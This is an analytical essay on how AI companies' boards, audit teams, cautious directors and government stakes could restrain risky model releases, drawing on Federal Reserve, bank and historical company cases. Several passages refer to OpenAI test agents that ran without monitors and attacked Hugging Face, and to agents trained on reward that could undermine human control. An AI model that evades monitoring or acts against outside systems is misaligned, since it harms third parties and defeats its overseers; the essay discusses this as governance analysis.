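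In the later lawsuit over the door plug, records showing that the board now discussed safety regularly helped Boeing's directors. Directors therefore have a much stronger reason to create a record of paying attention than to make good decisions. A board could hear a ten-minute presentation on the risks of a new model, note in the minutes that it had discussed them, and approve the release. Lawyers often help write minutes with a future judge in mind, which can produce the bland pronouncements Greenspan feared. Even so, the law's main benefit is that it gets boards to discuss a subject at all. The ice cream company's directors would have been better informed if fear of a lawsuit had put food safety on their agenda.

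In March 2025 Delaware narrowed the company records that shareholders can inspect. The law now lists the records they can normally ask for, which include board minutes and the papers directors received for their decisions, but not emails or text messages. To get anything more, a shareholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the particular records are essential. If a company has no minutes, a court can order it to hand over records that serve the same purpose.

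The change makes formal minutes more important and easier to exploit. An executive who raises an awkward subject only by text message leaves much less for shareholders to find. Sutskever's memo about Altman, which he sent to OpenAI's directors in a disappearing email, would probably have fallen outside the list. A recording of a board meeting would probably fall outside it too, as long as the company also kept ordinary minutes. Shareholders could still demand the recording later, but only if their lawsuit had survived a motion to dismiss without it.

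### Conversations outside the meeting

The most common objection to recording is that people will make their decisions somewhere else. Greenspan told Congress in 1993 that members would hold private talks beforehand and use the meeting to announce positions they had already agreed on.

Swank and colleagues model why a committee might move its arguments out of a meeting if the debate will be published. Three experts want to make a good decision and to look competent. Disagreement makes them look less competent, because capable people with good information should reach the same answer. In a private meeting, they can argue and then present a united front. If the debate will be published, they argue beforehand, over lunch or in a colleague's office.

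If all three attend the lunch, publication has changed nothing. Publication does more damage when only two attend, because they settle their position without hearing what the third knows. A decision made this way is typically worse than one made in an ordinary closed meeting.

Something like this happened at the Federal Reserve. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, wrote that Greenspan would visit each governor before a meeting to explain how he was leaning. Later he did this at a gathering of the governors the day before, which Meyer found a much truer exchange of ideas than the official meeting. The regional presidents did not attend, and their dissents fell less than the governors' did, as the theory predicts.

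But Meyer arrived after the transcripts became public, so his account can't show that publication caused the private talks. Private talks also can't explain all of the new conformity, because Hansen and colleagues found stronger results when they looked only at the regional presidents, who had fewer chances to talk to Greenspan beforehand.

The US Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 requires many federal agencies run by several members to deliberate in public, with exceptions for matters such as trade secrets. It applies whenever enough members to make a decision discuss official business together. The Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee is not bound by the act but tries to stay close to it while keeping its meetings closed. As Hansen and colleagues point out, following the act rules out a private meeting of the whole committee beforehand, but not a series of one-on-one conversations.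 Members of covered agencies have long complained that the act pushes them to vote in writing and communicate through their aides.

A similar rule for Anthropic's seven directors would leave any three of them free to talk in private, since a meeting needs four. A chief executive could also phone each director in turn. The non-employee directors whom the executives trust least are the most likely to be left out of these conversations. Full publication could therefore leave them knowing less than before.

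Directors should be less likely to move their arguments out of recorded meetings if only a regulator can hear the recordings, because disagreeing in front of a discreet official does little harm to their public reputation. Some would still do it for fear of legal trouble. A company could also require executives to put any safety information they give one director into the board papers for all of them. This rule would be hard to enforce against a quick phone call, but it would make an omission a clear breach.

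Recordings of OpenAI's board meetings would have shown what Altman told the full board about safety reviews, and that nobody mentioned ChatGPT at them before its launch. They would not have settled whether Altman misled one director about another's view of Helen Toner, because that dispute was about a private conversation.

### Secrets, and who keeps the recording

The board of an AI company has to discuss weaknesses in its security, the abilities of unreleased models and its plans against competitors. If meetings were broadcast live, rivals and attackers would learn all of this or, more likely, executives would stop telling the directors about it, leaving the board less informed.

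Delaying publication of the transcripts would protect some confidential information. Plans for interest rates are of little use to outsiders after five years, and the same is probably true of most plans for training a model. A flaw in how a company protects its models could last longer, so somebody would need to remove any mention of it before publication. The Federal Reserve already removes a small amount of confidential material from its transcripts.

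Five years is also a long time in AI. If OpenAI published its board's discussions of the Hugging Face attack on that schedule, they would appear in 2031. By then the executives might have left, and any dangerous model would have long been in use. Publishing that late can't stop a particular decision, but the prospect of it might influence one, since members of the rate-setting committee changed their behaviour at once even though nobody would read their words for five years. A delay of a year or two, with security details removed, might keep most of that effect and produce records that people could still use.

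A board that records its meetings would also need someone independent of the executives to keep the recordings, and directors would need to be able to meet without executives present. Otherwise the chief executive could use the recordings to learn which directors were turning against him. In most companies, the secretary who writes the minutes works closely with the chief executive. The OpenAI directors who planned to dismiss Altman could hardly have discussed it in a recorded meeting if his staff controlled the recording.

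### Transcripts without power

The Federal Reserve has published its transcripts for three decades, and the chair still usually prevails. University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) describes evidence that the chair's preferred change in interest rates is reflected almost one-for-one in the committee's decision, while other members' preferences have only a weak effect. Discussion still influences how members see the options and the risks. Readers of a transcript can see who disagreed, but they can't do anything about it, and the decision is five years old by then.

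Recording would do even less at a company like Meta, where the person with most of the votes is also the chief executive. Recording is more promising where somebody already has the authority to act but lacks information. OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trustees could both use a record of what executives knew and when. In the worked example at the start, better information doubled the chance of restraint, but only because the overseer was already likely to have enough authority.

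### The decision register

Rosenbacke and colleagues try to avoid several of these problems by recording decisions instead of conversations. Before each important decision took effect, someone would record who made it, who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, and whether the company could still stop or undo it. Someone would later add what happened.

The public summary would name the person responsible for the decision and state whether anyone had challenged it and whether that person had overridden a warning. Only an outside supervisor would see the names of those who objected, so that a junior employee could object without being punished. The company could withhold other details if it stated why and for how long, but it could not hide the existence of an entry.

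This design is better than a published transcript in at least two ways. Objectors have less reason to conform, because the public never learns who they were. Each entry also puts the decision next to its result, which is the information Prat's argument supports providing. In a small team, however, colleagues would easily guess who had objected, and the executive they had challenged would normally know already, so protecting objectors from their boss is much harder than protecting them from the public.

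The register would also cover decisions that never come before a board. Rosenbacke and colleagues want it to include choices made long before a release, such as which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor. Under this proposal, a named senior person at OpenAI would have had to take responsibility for continuing the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face, and to answer any objection in writing. That might have led someone to ask what the agents were doing, but requiring a signature would not have helped staff understand the warning signs they misread.

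The proposal would be hard to carry out because a release may follow hundreds of smaller decisions. If employees must record them all, they will fill in many entries carelessly and reviewers will miss the important ones. If they record only the important ones, executives will probably choose which those are. OpenAI's safety committee has the same problem, since someone must decide which matters count as "safety and security".

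People may also start choosing whatever is easiest to defend. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. They would judge people on whether they disclosed the evidence and answered the warnings, whatever the outcome. That is fairer, but it has the same weakness as the Boeing cases, where a well-documented process protected directors whose efforts had failed.

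Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in companies adopting something like this. They don't claim that a register is enough. If it can't lead to any consequence, they write, "the name is decoration". They also want a supervisor with the power to stop certain actions, first under a contract and eventually under law.

The proposed order of these measures creates a gap. A company could start its register next week without anyone's agreement, but the supervisor meant to read the full version does not exist yet. Until one does, only the company would hold the evidence and the objectors' names, and outsiders would have to trust its summary.

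Existing bodies could fill part of that gap. OpenAI could give its safety committee the full register now, and Anthropic could do the same for its trustees, without revealing anything to competitors. OpenAI's committee would no longer have to guess which questions to ask about a model, and it could halt the release if it found that an executive had overridden a warning without a good answer.

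## Cautious directors

OpenAI's safety committee could learn from a decision register that an executive had overridden a warning, but its members would still have to be willing to halt the release. Appointing directors who are more cautious than the executives seems the simplest way to make that more likely. People often call such directors "risk-averse", a term that covers three attitudes with different consequences.

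### Three kinds of caution

In economics, a risk-averse person turns down some gambles that pay well on average, because a large loss would hurt them more than an equally large gain would please them. A director can also seem risk-averse because they think catastrophe is more likely than their colleagues do. Or they may agree with their colleagues about the odds and be just as willing to gamble, but give weight to harm to people outside the company.

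Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a model ready for release. A successful release would raise the company's value to $110 billion. If the model caused a disaster, the company's value would fall to $10 billion and outsiders would suffer $200 billion of damage. Waiting leaves the company at $100 billion and harms nobody. The typical director puts the chance of disaster at 5% and cares only about the company's average value, which is 0.95 × 110 + 0.05 × 10 = $105 billion after a release. Each of the other directors in the table differs from the typical one in one respect.

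| Director | What is different | Value of releasing ($ billion) | Value of waiting ($ billion) | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | Nothing | 105 | 100 | Release |
| Dislikes gambles | Halving the company's value would hurt as much as doubling it would please | 97.6 | 100 | Wait |
| Expects disaster | Puts its chance at 15% | 95 | 100 | Wait |
| Counts outsiders | Subtracts their average loss of $10 billion | 95 | 100 | Wait |

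(The figure of 97.6 comes from averaging the logarithms of the two possible company values, a standard way of representing a dislike of gambles.)

Good test results might change the mind of the director who expects disaster, while insurance for the company might satisfy the one who dislikes gambles. That insurance would do nothing for the public unless it also paid the victims.

The difference matters most when the company would escape the damage. Suppose a disaster would do the same harm to outsiders but leave the company worth $100 billion. A release could then only help the company, so the director who dislikes gambles and the one who expects disaster would both vote for it. The director who counts harm to outsiders would still narrowly vote to wait, because by that count releasing would be worth $99.5 billion and waiting $100 billion. Someone who wants directors to protect the public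 should therefore look for concern for outsiders as well as caution.

OpenAI's rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions settles whose interests directors should consider, but directors still have to judge how likely a catastrophe is. Two directors could apply the rule sincerely and vote differently because one expects a disaster and the other does not. The choice of directors therefore matters even at a company with a good charter.

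### What cautious and expert boards did at banks

The best evidence on how a board's membership affects risk comes from banks. A bank's shareholders, like an AI developer's, keep the profits when a gamble succeeds, but others bear part of the loss when it fails badly.

Pathan (2009), in *Strong boards, CEO power and bank risk-taking*, studied 1,534 observations of 212 large US bank holding companies between 1997 and 2004. He called a board strong if its structure made it more likely to serve shareholders. Banks with strong boards took more risk, particularly those with small boards and few restrictions on shareholders' rights. Banks whose chief executives had more power over the board took less risk.

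A probable reason is that shareholders can spread their money across many companies, whereas a bank's chief executive has a job, a reputation and often a fortune tied up in one. The chief executive may therefore be more cautious than the shareholders. This may not be true of AI companies, whose founders often believe that they have to reach AGI before someone less responsible does. But Pathan's result is a reason not to assume that a stronger board makes a company safer, because the board's effect depends on whom the directors are trying to serve.

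Knowledge of the business did not make bank directors cautious either. *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found that US banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the 2007–2008 financial crisis, whether measured from their accounts or from market prices. These banks performed slightly better than others before the crisis and much worse during it. The researchers suggest that the experts supported risks that looked good for shareholders at the time.

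Directors who understand AI might find a dangerous ability that others would miss, but they might also be more comfortable with a release because they understand the safeguards. Their expertise gives them better information but not a motive to use it.

The most encouraging study is about a senior employee, the chief risk officer. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored US bank holding companies on how strong and independent their risk management was. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive and was well paid compared with the chief executive, and if the board's risk committee was experienced and met often. During the financial crisis, banks that had scored higher beforehand had fewer bad loans, better returns and less tail risk (exposure to rare but very large losses). From 1995 to 2010, banks with a higher score in one year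 also tended to have lower tail risk and higher profits relative to assets the next year.

None of these studies proves cause and effect, because nobody assigned directors or risk officers to banks at random. A bank planning to enter complicated markets might recruit financial experts for that purpose, and a bank with a careful culture might pay its risk officer well and avoid bad loans. Ellul and Yerramilli measured risk management before the losses happened, so the losses can't have caused the scores, but the bank's culture could have caused both.

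Banks also have better evidence about their own risks. They have records of millions of past loans, and even a rare crisis has precedents. An AI developer has no record of past losses of control from which to calculate the odds of one, so its risk officer would have to rely on tests whose meaning people dispute. I expect a weak risk officer would do at least as much harm at an AI developer as at a bank, but a strong one might help less.

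### Paul Christiano joins OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and safety committee in September 2026. He led OpenAI's research from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. He helped develop the method of training models on people's judgments of their answers, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates frontier models. To avoid a conflict of interest, he will take no part in the center's work on OpenAI or in any of its model evaluations, so the government loses his help in those areas.

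In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within one year and 15% within three. He called these numbers subjective beliefs that convey roughly how big the problem is. Taken literally, they imply that he expects the annual risk to grow, from 4% in the first year to an average of about 6% in the second and third.

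Christiano's main worry is that AI could soon do all the work of AI research, so that each improvement would produce more and better AI researchers. He thinks this could take anywhere from several months to several years. Developers also train their AI agents to maximize reward, which could lead the agents to undermine human control to get it. Christiano believes that if people build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) without much more reliable alignment, they will permanently lose control of it and most people could die. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level.

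In the worked example, Christiano would probably resemble both the director who expects disaster and the one who counts outsiders. But his estimates don't show how he would vote on a particular release, because they cover the whole industry and include risks from training models and using them inside companies. If, for illustration, the 4% were spread evenly over twenty major releases in a year, each would carry a 0.2% risk. A director could think the industry's course very dangerous and still find no single release dangerous enough to stop. To act on his main worry, Christiano may need to influence how OpenAI automates its research, which involves no launch for the committee to review.

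### The votes he has and the votes he lacks

Outsiders know who sits on OpenAI's two boards but are less sure who sits on the committee. In June, Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) named Kolter, Adam D'Angelo and Paul Nakasone as members. When Kolter joined in 2024, OpenAI had also listed Taylor, Altman and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. With Christiano's arrival, the committee has five members if Seligman is still on it, and probably four if she isn't.

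The table assumes that everyone votes and that the committee and the Foundation's board decide by simple majority.

| Decision | Who votes | Votes needed | Christiano's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order a halt to a release | The committee's four or five members | 3 | One vote |
| Dismiss the chief executive | OpenAI Group's eight non-employee directors | 6, under the two-thirds rule | Observer without a vote |
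| Replace OpenAI Group's directors | The Foundation's eleven directors | 6 | One vote |

In a committee of four, Christiano's vote does not reduce the number of other colleagues Kolter needs to halt a release. Before Christiano joined, Kolter needed one of his two colleagues for a majority. With Christiano's support he still needs one of them, because a majority now takes three votes instead of two. In a committee of five, Kolter needed two of his three colleagues before Christiano joined, and with Christiano's support he needs only one of them.

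The result also depends on how the committee handles a tie. The California Attorney General's agreement with OpenAI gives the committee an "effective approval right" as well as the authority to halt a release. If OpenAI can't release a model until a majority approves, a two-to-two vote stops the release. If the company may go ahead unless a majority objects, the same vote allows it. Kolter and Christiano could therefore stop a release by themselves only under the first procedure. The board's unpublished resolution on the committee's authority might settle which procedure applies.

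A majority on the committee might also not have the final say, because the rest of the Foundation's board outnumbers the committee and could presumably replace some of its members. The duty to notify California covers material changes to the committee's authority, but not to its membership. The committee still has some protection in practice, since replacing members in the middle of a dispute would look terrible and the attorney general might well object.

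Christiano has no direct vote on dismissing Altman, but as an observer on OpenAI Group's board he can hear the directors' discussions and argue with them, which has some value.

### Who chooses the cautious director?

Executives can weaken this measure by influencing who is chosen as a director. Altman sits on the Foundation's board, and the public does not know what part he played in choosing Christiano. The attorneys general may have helped create the vacancy by requiring a second nonprofit-only director, but the agreement did not oblige OpenAI to fill it with someone so worried about AI.

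The July appointments suggest other priorities. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, read the choice of David Vélez and Robin Vince as preparation for selling shares to the public. Both can vote on dismissing Altman, but Christiano, the safety specialist who joined two months later, cannot. This isn't necessarily a slight to him, because a director who serves only the nonprofit owes nothing to shareholders, which was the purpose of the requirement. Vince may also be cautious, since he was once chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

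Minton, Taillard and Williamson tested whether their results arose because powerful chief executives picked experts who would approve anything, and found that this was not the explanation. Directors can apparently support a great deal of risk even when nobody picked them for that purpose, so an honest selection process would not be enough to produce a cautious board.

The most cautious candidates may also rule themselves out, because a person who thinks nobody should build AGI is unlikely to join the board of a company founded to build it. Christiano accepted because he believes OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion". A board can probably recruit people who would delay a model, but it will struggle to find anyone who would close the company.

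### A respected name on the board

A lone cautious director may reassure the public without changing what the company does. In its announcement, the Foundation described Christiano as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and said that people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions strengthen its governance. OpenAI benefits from that description even if the other directors always outvote him.

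Christiano tried to limit this effect. He wrote that joining was "not an endorsement or criticism" of OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. By that standard, his presence should not reassure anyone until there are such results. But much of the committee's work is secret, so outsiders may struggle to tell whether he has changed anything.

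Some people who share Christiano's concerns think the appointment will do more harm than good. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of his statement, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, one critic argued that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the critic, to behave with less integrity. The critic resigned from Constellation, an AI safety community influenced by Christiano's views, partly in protest. Others noted that Christiano had already softened his public writing because he was a director.

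Another commenter defended a division of labour in which some thoughtful people join powerful institutions and speak less freely in public, while others stay independent. I find this persuasive as long as the independent group remains large. It works less well if the best-informed critics all join companies, because outsiders would then have nobody as well informed to explain what those companies are doing.

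A director can also have influence without winning votes. Kolter testified that the committee had delayed models just by asking for more data, and one member can raise a question that executives would not have put on the agenda. Christiano could ask which tests run without monitors, or what would make OpenAI slow its automated research. How much he learns depends on how honestly and completely the staff answer. He may also have fewer allies there than he once would. Not For Private Gain reports significant turnover among OpenAI's safety specialists, including the head of safety systems, who announced his departure days before the attack on Hugging Face.

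### Resigning, or losing the seat

Cautious directors often don't stay on the board for long. Three of the four who voted to remove Altman in 2023 lost their seats within days. Directors who disagree with a company can also resign, which makes the board less cautious unless their replacements are as cautious as they were.

A well-known director can gain some power by threatening to resign, because a company that recruited a respected critic would be embarrassed if that critic left in protest. The threat is stronger if the director can explain why they left. On LessWrong, readers asked Christiano about the agreement he signed when he left OpenAI in 2021. He confirmed that it was the company's standard one, which others have described as forbidding former employees to disparage OpenAI. He had not addressed the matter publicly before, which one commenter saw as evidence that he might not speak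 out when it mattered. Another reader who had shared that concern found his reply reasonable. Christiano added that he holds no OpenAI shares, so he would not lose money on them by criticising the company.

A company that wanted its directors to be credible could promise in writing to let them explain why they resigned, except for security details and trade secrets. US securities rules require a listed company to disclose when a director resigns over a disagreement about its operations, policies or practices. If OpenAI Group goes public, this rule would cover its directors but probably not Christiano, who sits on the Foundation's board.

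A director can resign only once, and one who leaves over a small dispute will have no vote in a larger one later. But a director who keeps waiting for a sufficiently serious dispute may end up accepting a series of small compromises. Directors would benefit from writing down in advance, perhaps privately, what would justify leaving.

### When caution is a mistake

Directors can also be too cautious. The worked example assumed that waiting was free, but in practice a delay can lose a company customers or let a competitor get ahead. If waiting cost $6 billion, the company would be worth $94 billion if it waited, and all three cautious directors would vote to release. Delay can also deprive outsiders of something valuable, such as a better medical tool. The director who counts the harm to outsiders should also count the benefits to them, and would vote to release if those benefits averaged more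 than $5 billion.

If a director objects to every release, colleagues can't tell from those objections which models are unusually dangerous, and they may start making decisions before that director arrives at meetings.

However, rushing a release can also lose shareholders money. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, gives the example of Google's chatbot Bard. After it made mistakes in a public demonstration, the share price of Google's parent company fell 9%, a loss of $100 billion in market value. Shareholders lost this much after an embarrassment, not a catastrophe, which suggests that some delays would be in their interest even if directors ignored everyone else.

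Mistaken caution is also usually easier to correct than a mistaken release. A board that delays a safe model can release it a month later, but it can't undo a permanent loss of control. This is a good reason to lean towards waiting when the evidence is unclear and the possible harm is irreversible, but a much weaker one when the worst likely failure is an embarrassing demonstration.

### Auditors who report to the board

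A cautious director still needs to know what is happening inside the company. Schuett proposes an internal audit team, whose staff work for the company but report directly to the board rather than to senior executives. Besides checking accounts, these auditors would examine whether the company's ways of finding and controlling risks work.

Many banks and other listed companies divide responsibility for risk among three groups. The people who build and sell products manage the risks. Specialists in risk and compliance advise them and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors check both groups' work and tell the directors how far they can rely on it. For example, a chief risk officer might report that a model poses little risk, while the head of internal audit reports that the method behind that estimate is flawed.

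At an AI developer, Schuett suggests that auditors could:

- examine how staff decide which dangerous abilities to test for, and whether people who want to launch a model are interpreting its results too kindly
- attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to see whether the company is keeping the promises in its safety policy
- hire outside specialists to try to break through its security
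- take reports from employees who fear retaliation, such as an engineer whose manager threatens to fire anyone who raises concerns about a model

Auditors routinely compare a company's policies with its practice, and such a team might recently have found gaps between the two at OpenAI. The company had emphasised the importance of monitoring models that it used internally, yet its monitors did not run on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI also promises a review at least once a year, but *Not For Private Gain* found that the company had not updated the framework for seventeen months. Auditors could have told the committee whether those reviews had taken place.

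Schuett acknowledges that auditors would annoy people and slow some decisions. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in its methods, which might have delayed the release by further weeks or months. Executives can also win auditors over informally, whatever the official reporting lines. The team's quality would depend on its members, and few people know both auditing and AI. He suggests training some auditors in AI and some AI governance experts in auditing.

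Experts seem to broadly support better risk management in principle. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 experts about 50 practices and received 51 responses. On average, 85% of respondents agreed that developers should adopt a given practice, and those who worked at the developers were more favourable than academics or people in civil society. But about a quarter answered "I don't know" about enterprise risk management, which means managing all of a company's risks together. That was the highest share for any practice, so even experts on AI safety may be unfamiliar with how other industries organise this work. Agreeing with a survey statement also doesn't commit a developer to act on it.

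In a 2024 version of his article, Schuett wrote that no frontier AI developer seemed to have an internal audit function, though some might have one they had not made public. It is unclear whether any has since set up a team with authority to examine the safety of its models. Developers that sell shares to the public will need stronger financial controls, and may hire internal auditors to check them. Internal auditors have traditionally concentrated on finance, so such a team could do its job well without looking at tests for dangerous capabilities.

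OpenAI Group must have an Audit & Risk committee made up entirely of independent directors, so auditors already have a natural place to report. I think they should also report on model safety directly to the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Kolter is entitled to attend the company's committee meetings and could hear the findings there, but a direct report would reach Christiano and the other members without depending on what Kolter passed on. The Safety and Security Committee could also choose what the auditors examine next, including work that will never lead to a release.

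## Government appointees on company boards

A chief executive usually has some influence over who becomes a director or auditor, and a majority of the board can outvote a cautious director. A director chosen by the government would be harder to remove, might know about threats the company can't see, and could warn officials who have the power to act. But such a director makes an AI company safer only if the government wants caution.

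### From former officials to golden shares

| Form | Who makes the choice | Power inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Former official as director | The company | One vote |
| Serving government appointee | The government | One vote, and usually a duty to report to officials |
| Government observer | The government | Hears discussions and reads board papers, but has no vote |
| Cleared outside director | The company, with the government's approval | One vote, and responsibility for protecting secrets |
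| Golden share | The government, which holds the share | A veto over named decisions |

A cleared director is one whom the government has investigated and allowed to see classified information.

Former officials give the government the least influence, because they owe the company the same duties as any other director and no longer take orders from the state. A golden share usually gives the government the most influence, because it can veto the decisions the share covers without persuading anyone.

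### Presidential directors at three companies

When Congress subsidised the first transcontinental railroad in the 1860s, it let the President appoint five of the Union Pacific's twenty directors. These government directors could not own shares in the company, and at least one had to sit on each of its committees. They sent their findings to the Secretary of the Interior, as the *Reports of the government directors of the Union Pacific Railroad Company* show. In principle, they had good access to information and little reason to protect the company.

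The railroad's government directors did not prevent fraud. Some of its leading shareholders also owned Crédit Mobilier, a construction company, and had the railroad overpay it for building the line. A federal commission estimated in 1888 that officers and directors had made $23.3 million this way, more than $1 billion in today's money, according to Trains magazine. One of the government directors, the congressman James Brooks, had obtained Crédit Mobilier shares for his family. The House of Representatives censured him in 1873.

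Congress tried the idea again in 1962, when it created Comsat to run the US part of a global satellite system. *Organization and Control of Communications Satellites* (Levin, 1965) describes the company as a compromise, because Congress rejected government ownership but would not leave the satellites entirely to the telephone companies. The President appointed three of Comsat's fifteen directors with the Senate's consent (statute reproduced by JAXA, Japan's space agency). Lee Loevinger, then a Justice Department official, recalled suggesting the presidential directors when the bill was stuck in the Senate, and thought the suggestion did as much as anything to break the deadlock (Comsat History's *Lee Loevinger*).

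A compromise of this kind can become law without anyone deciding what the new directors should do. The law professor Herman Schwartz wrote a 1965 article about Comsat's government-appointed directors and the conflicts built into its board. A director appointed by the President might try to serve the President, the public or the shareholders. These groups would disagree if, for example, a useful service to a poor country lost money. Comsat built a working satellite system, but its three presidential appointees probably contributed little to restraining the company. *Public Law 87-624* (1962) separately required the President to arrange a continuous review of Comsat's activities, and federal regulators oversaw it too.

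The third company, Fannie Mae, buys home loans from lenders so that they can lend more. Congress privatized it in 1968 but reserved five board seats for presidential appointees, who had the same duties as the directors elected by shareholders. Appointees were on the board when, according to regulators, the company manipulated its accounts. Fannie Mae paid $400 million in 2006 to settle the charges. The White House had stopped filling the seats by then, and Congress abolished them in 2008, the year the government took control of the company to keep it from collapsing.

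The appointees were a minority on all three companies' boards. The table shows how many other directors they had to win over to block a proposal, assuming every director attended and a tie was enough to block it.

| Company | Directors | Presidential appointees | Other votes needed to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union Pacific, from 1864 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Comsat | 15 | 3 | 5 |
| Fannie Mae, early 2000s | 18 | 5 | 4 |

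The appointees may have prevented some abuses that nobody recorded. But at two of the three companies, they sat on the board throughout serious misconduct. Giving them more votes might not have helped at Union Pacific, where one of them was profiting from the misconduct.

### Cleared directors at foreign-owned contractors

The US Defense Department asks more of foreign-owned companies that work on its secret programmes. It will not let them handle classified information until they have limited the owner's influence, and the limits depend on how much control the owner has:

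- If a foreign shareholder can appoint directors but does not control the company, the board must include at least one outside director whom the department has approved.
- If the foreign owner does control it, the approved outside directors must outnumber the owner's representatives.
- For the most sensitive work, the owner may have to hand nearly all of its voting rights to cleared US citizens. It keeps the profits and a say in a few decisions, such as selling the company.

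The outside directors and any cleared executives on the board form a government security committee, which is responsible for keeping secrets from the owner. The company reports to a Pentagon security agency every year. BAE Systems, a British company, has run a large American defence business under such an agreement for years.

Unlike the President's appointees at Comsat, these directors have a specific job. They also have strong backing, because if the company ignores them, the department can withdraw its clearance and so end its classified work. Employees can't easily block this penalty by threatening to leave, since a new employer would need a clearance too.

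The system's record is hard for outsiders to judge, because successful spying seldom becomes public. Officials still need to check what approved directors are doing, and in 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the department could not ensure its oversight of these contractors was sufficient.

A similar arrangement could suit an AI developer. The government would approve some of the directors, those directors would run a committee with a written remit, and the company would lose a valuable permission if it overrode them. OpenAI already has such a committee, and agreements with two state attorneys general protect it, but no permission of this kind depends on the committee's approval. The harder problem is that directors at an AI developer would have less guidance than a contractor's directors, who enforce rules about who may see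 which documents. No rule yet defines when a model is too dangerous to train. The directors would also have to guard against the company's own executives, not only a distant owner, and they would depend on those executives for information.

### A veto at US Steel and a stake in Intel

In 2025 the US government took a golden share in US Steel as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company (Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*). The share gives the President a veto over decisions such as moving the headquarters from Pittsburgh, sending jobs abroad or closing certain plants early. The government has since used the share to stop the company from closing a plant in Illinois, according to Hindustan Times' *The Socialist Temptation of Sam Altman*, an opinion article opposing state ownership.

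So a golden share can work where a few board seats might not, though the government used this one to keep something running that managers wanted to shut. France has also used its stake in the carmaker Renault to prevent plant closures, according to the same article. Politicians have an obvious reason to protect local jobs. But restraining an AI company would usually mean stopping something that managers, customers and investors all want to continue, to protect people who may never learn they were in danger. A government with a veto over an AI developer might even block a cautious decision, such as withdrawing a model that the army or many businesses relied on.

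The veto would also cover only the decisions on its list, so a veto over releases would not have stopped the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

The government's stake in the chipmaker Intel gives it much less control. In August 2025 it acquired about 10% of the company for $8.9 billion that it had already promised in grants, and took no board seat (betterthanrandom, in *Wind of change*). The clearest change since then has been in the government's attitude. President Trump had publicly attacked Intel's chief executive, but began supporting the company once the government owned part of it, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). By 2026 the shares had risen almost sixfold. LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism* calls the arrangement "corporate capture" and argues that it entrenches a powerful company while weakening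 the state's ability to direct the economy.

### Public shares in AI companies

Sam Altman has proposed that each leading US developer give the government 5% of its shares. *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's contribution would have been worth about $42.6 billion in July 2026. Altman presents the proposal as a way to share the gains from AI with the public. The Irish Times reports that OpenAI hoped it would clear political obstacles, at a time when US scrutiny had delayed OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

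Giving the US government a 5% stake in OpenAI would probably do little to restrain the company's executives. The plan includes no board seats (Chivers, 2026, *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake*), and it would give the government a reason to want a high share price. If a safety delay cut OpenAI's value by 10%, the government would lose about $4.3 billion on paper. That loss would be tiny compared with the federal budget, but a president who had boasted about the investment might still care. Trump has said that he should have asked for a larger stake in Intel.

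Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June 2026 that would go much further. It would require companies with more than $200 million in annual AI revenue to hand over half of their shares, and an independent commission would vote those shares. Sanders said of AI that the public "must have the ability to slow it down" (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*).

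The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would have the commission place as many directors as it could on each company's board. These directors would have a clearer purpose than Comsat's appointees, because they would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency, even at shareholders' expense. The seven commissioners could not own shares in AI companies, and the President could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. The commissioners would also have to publish their votes.

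These five goals can conflict. Cancelling a release might protect the public but threaten the company's solvency, and the bill does not rank one above the other. The commission also could not use its votes to coordinate competing companies. It would own half of every leading developer but probably could not make them all slow down together, which may be the most useful thing such an owner could do.

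The bill would also affect Anthropic's trust. The commission would receive half of every class of shares, which on a literal reading includes the class that elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. The trustees might then need the commission's agreement to fill those seats.

TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* notes that Congress is very unlikely to pass the bill. People who favour public ownership also disagree about board seats. The Nation (2026) supports them as a way for officials to steer companies from the inside. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End* would avoid them or give them to independent people with a narrow financial remit, because officials might use them to politicise models or protect favoured companies. That remit would make abuse less likely, but it would also leave the directors with no mandate to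 object to a dangerous model.

### Paul Nakasone at OpenAI

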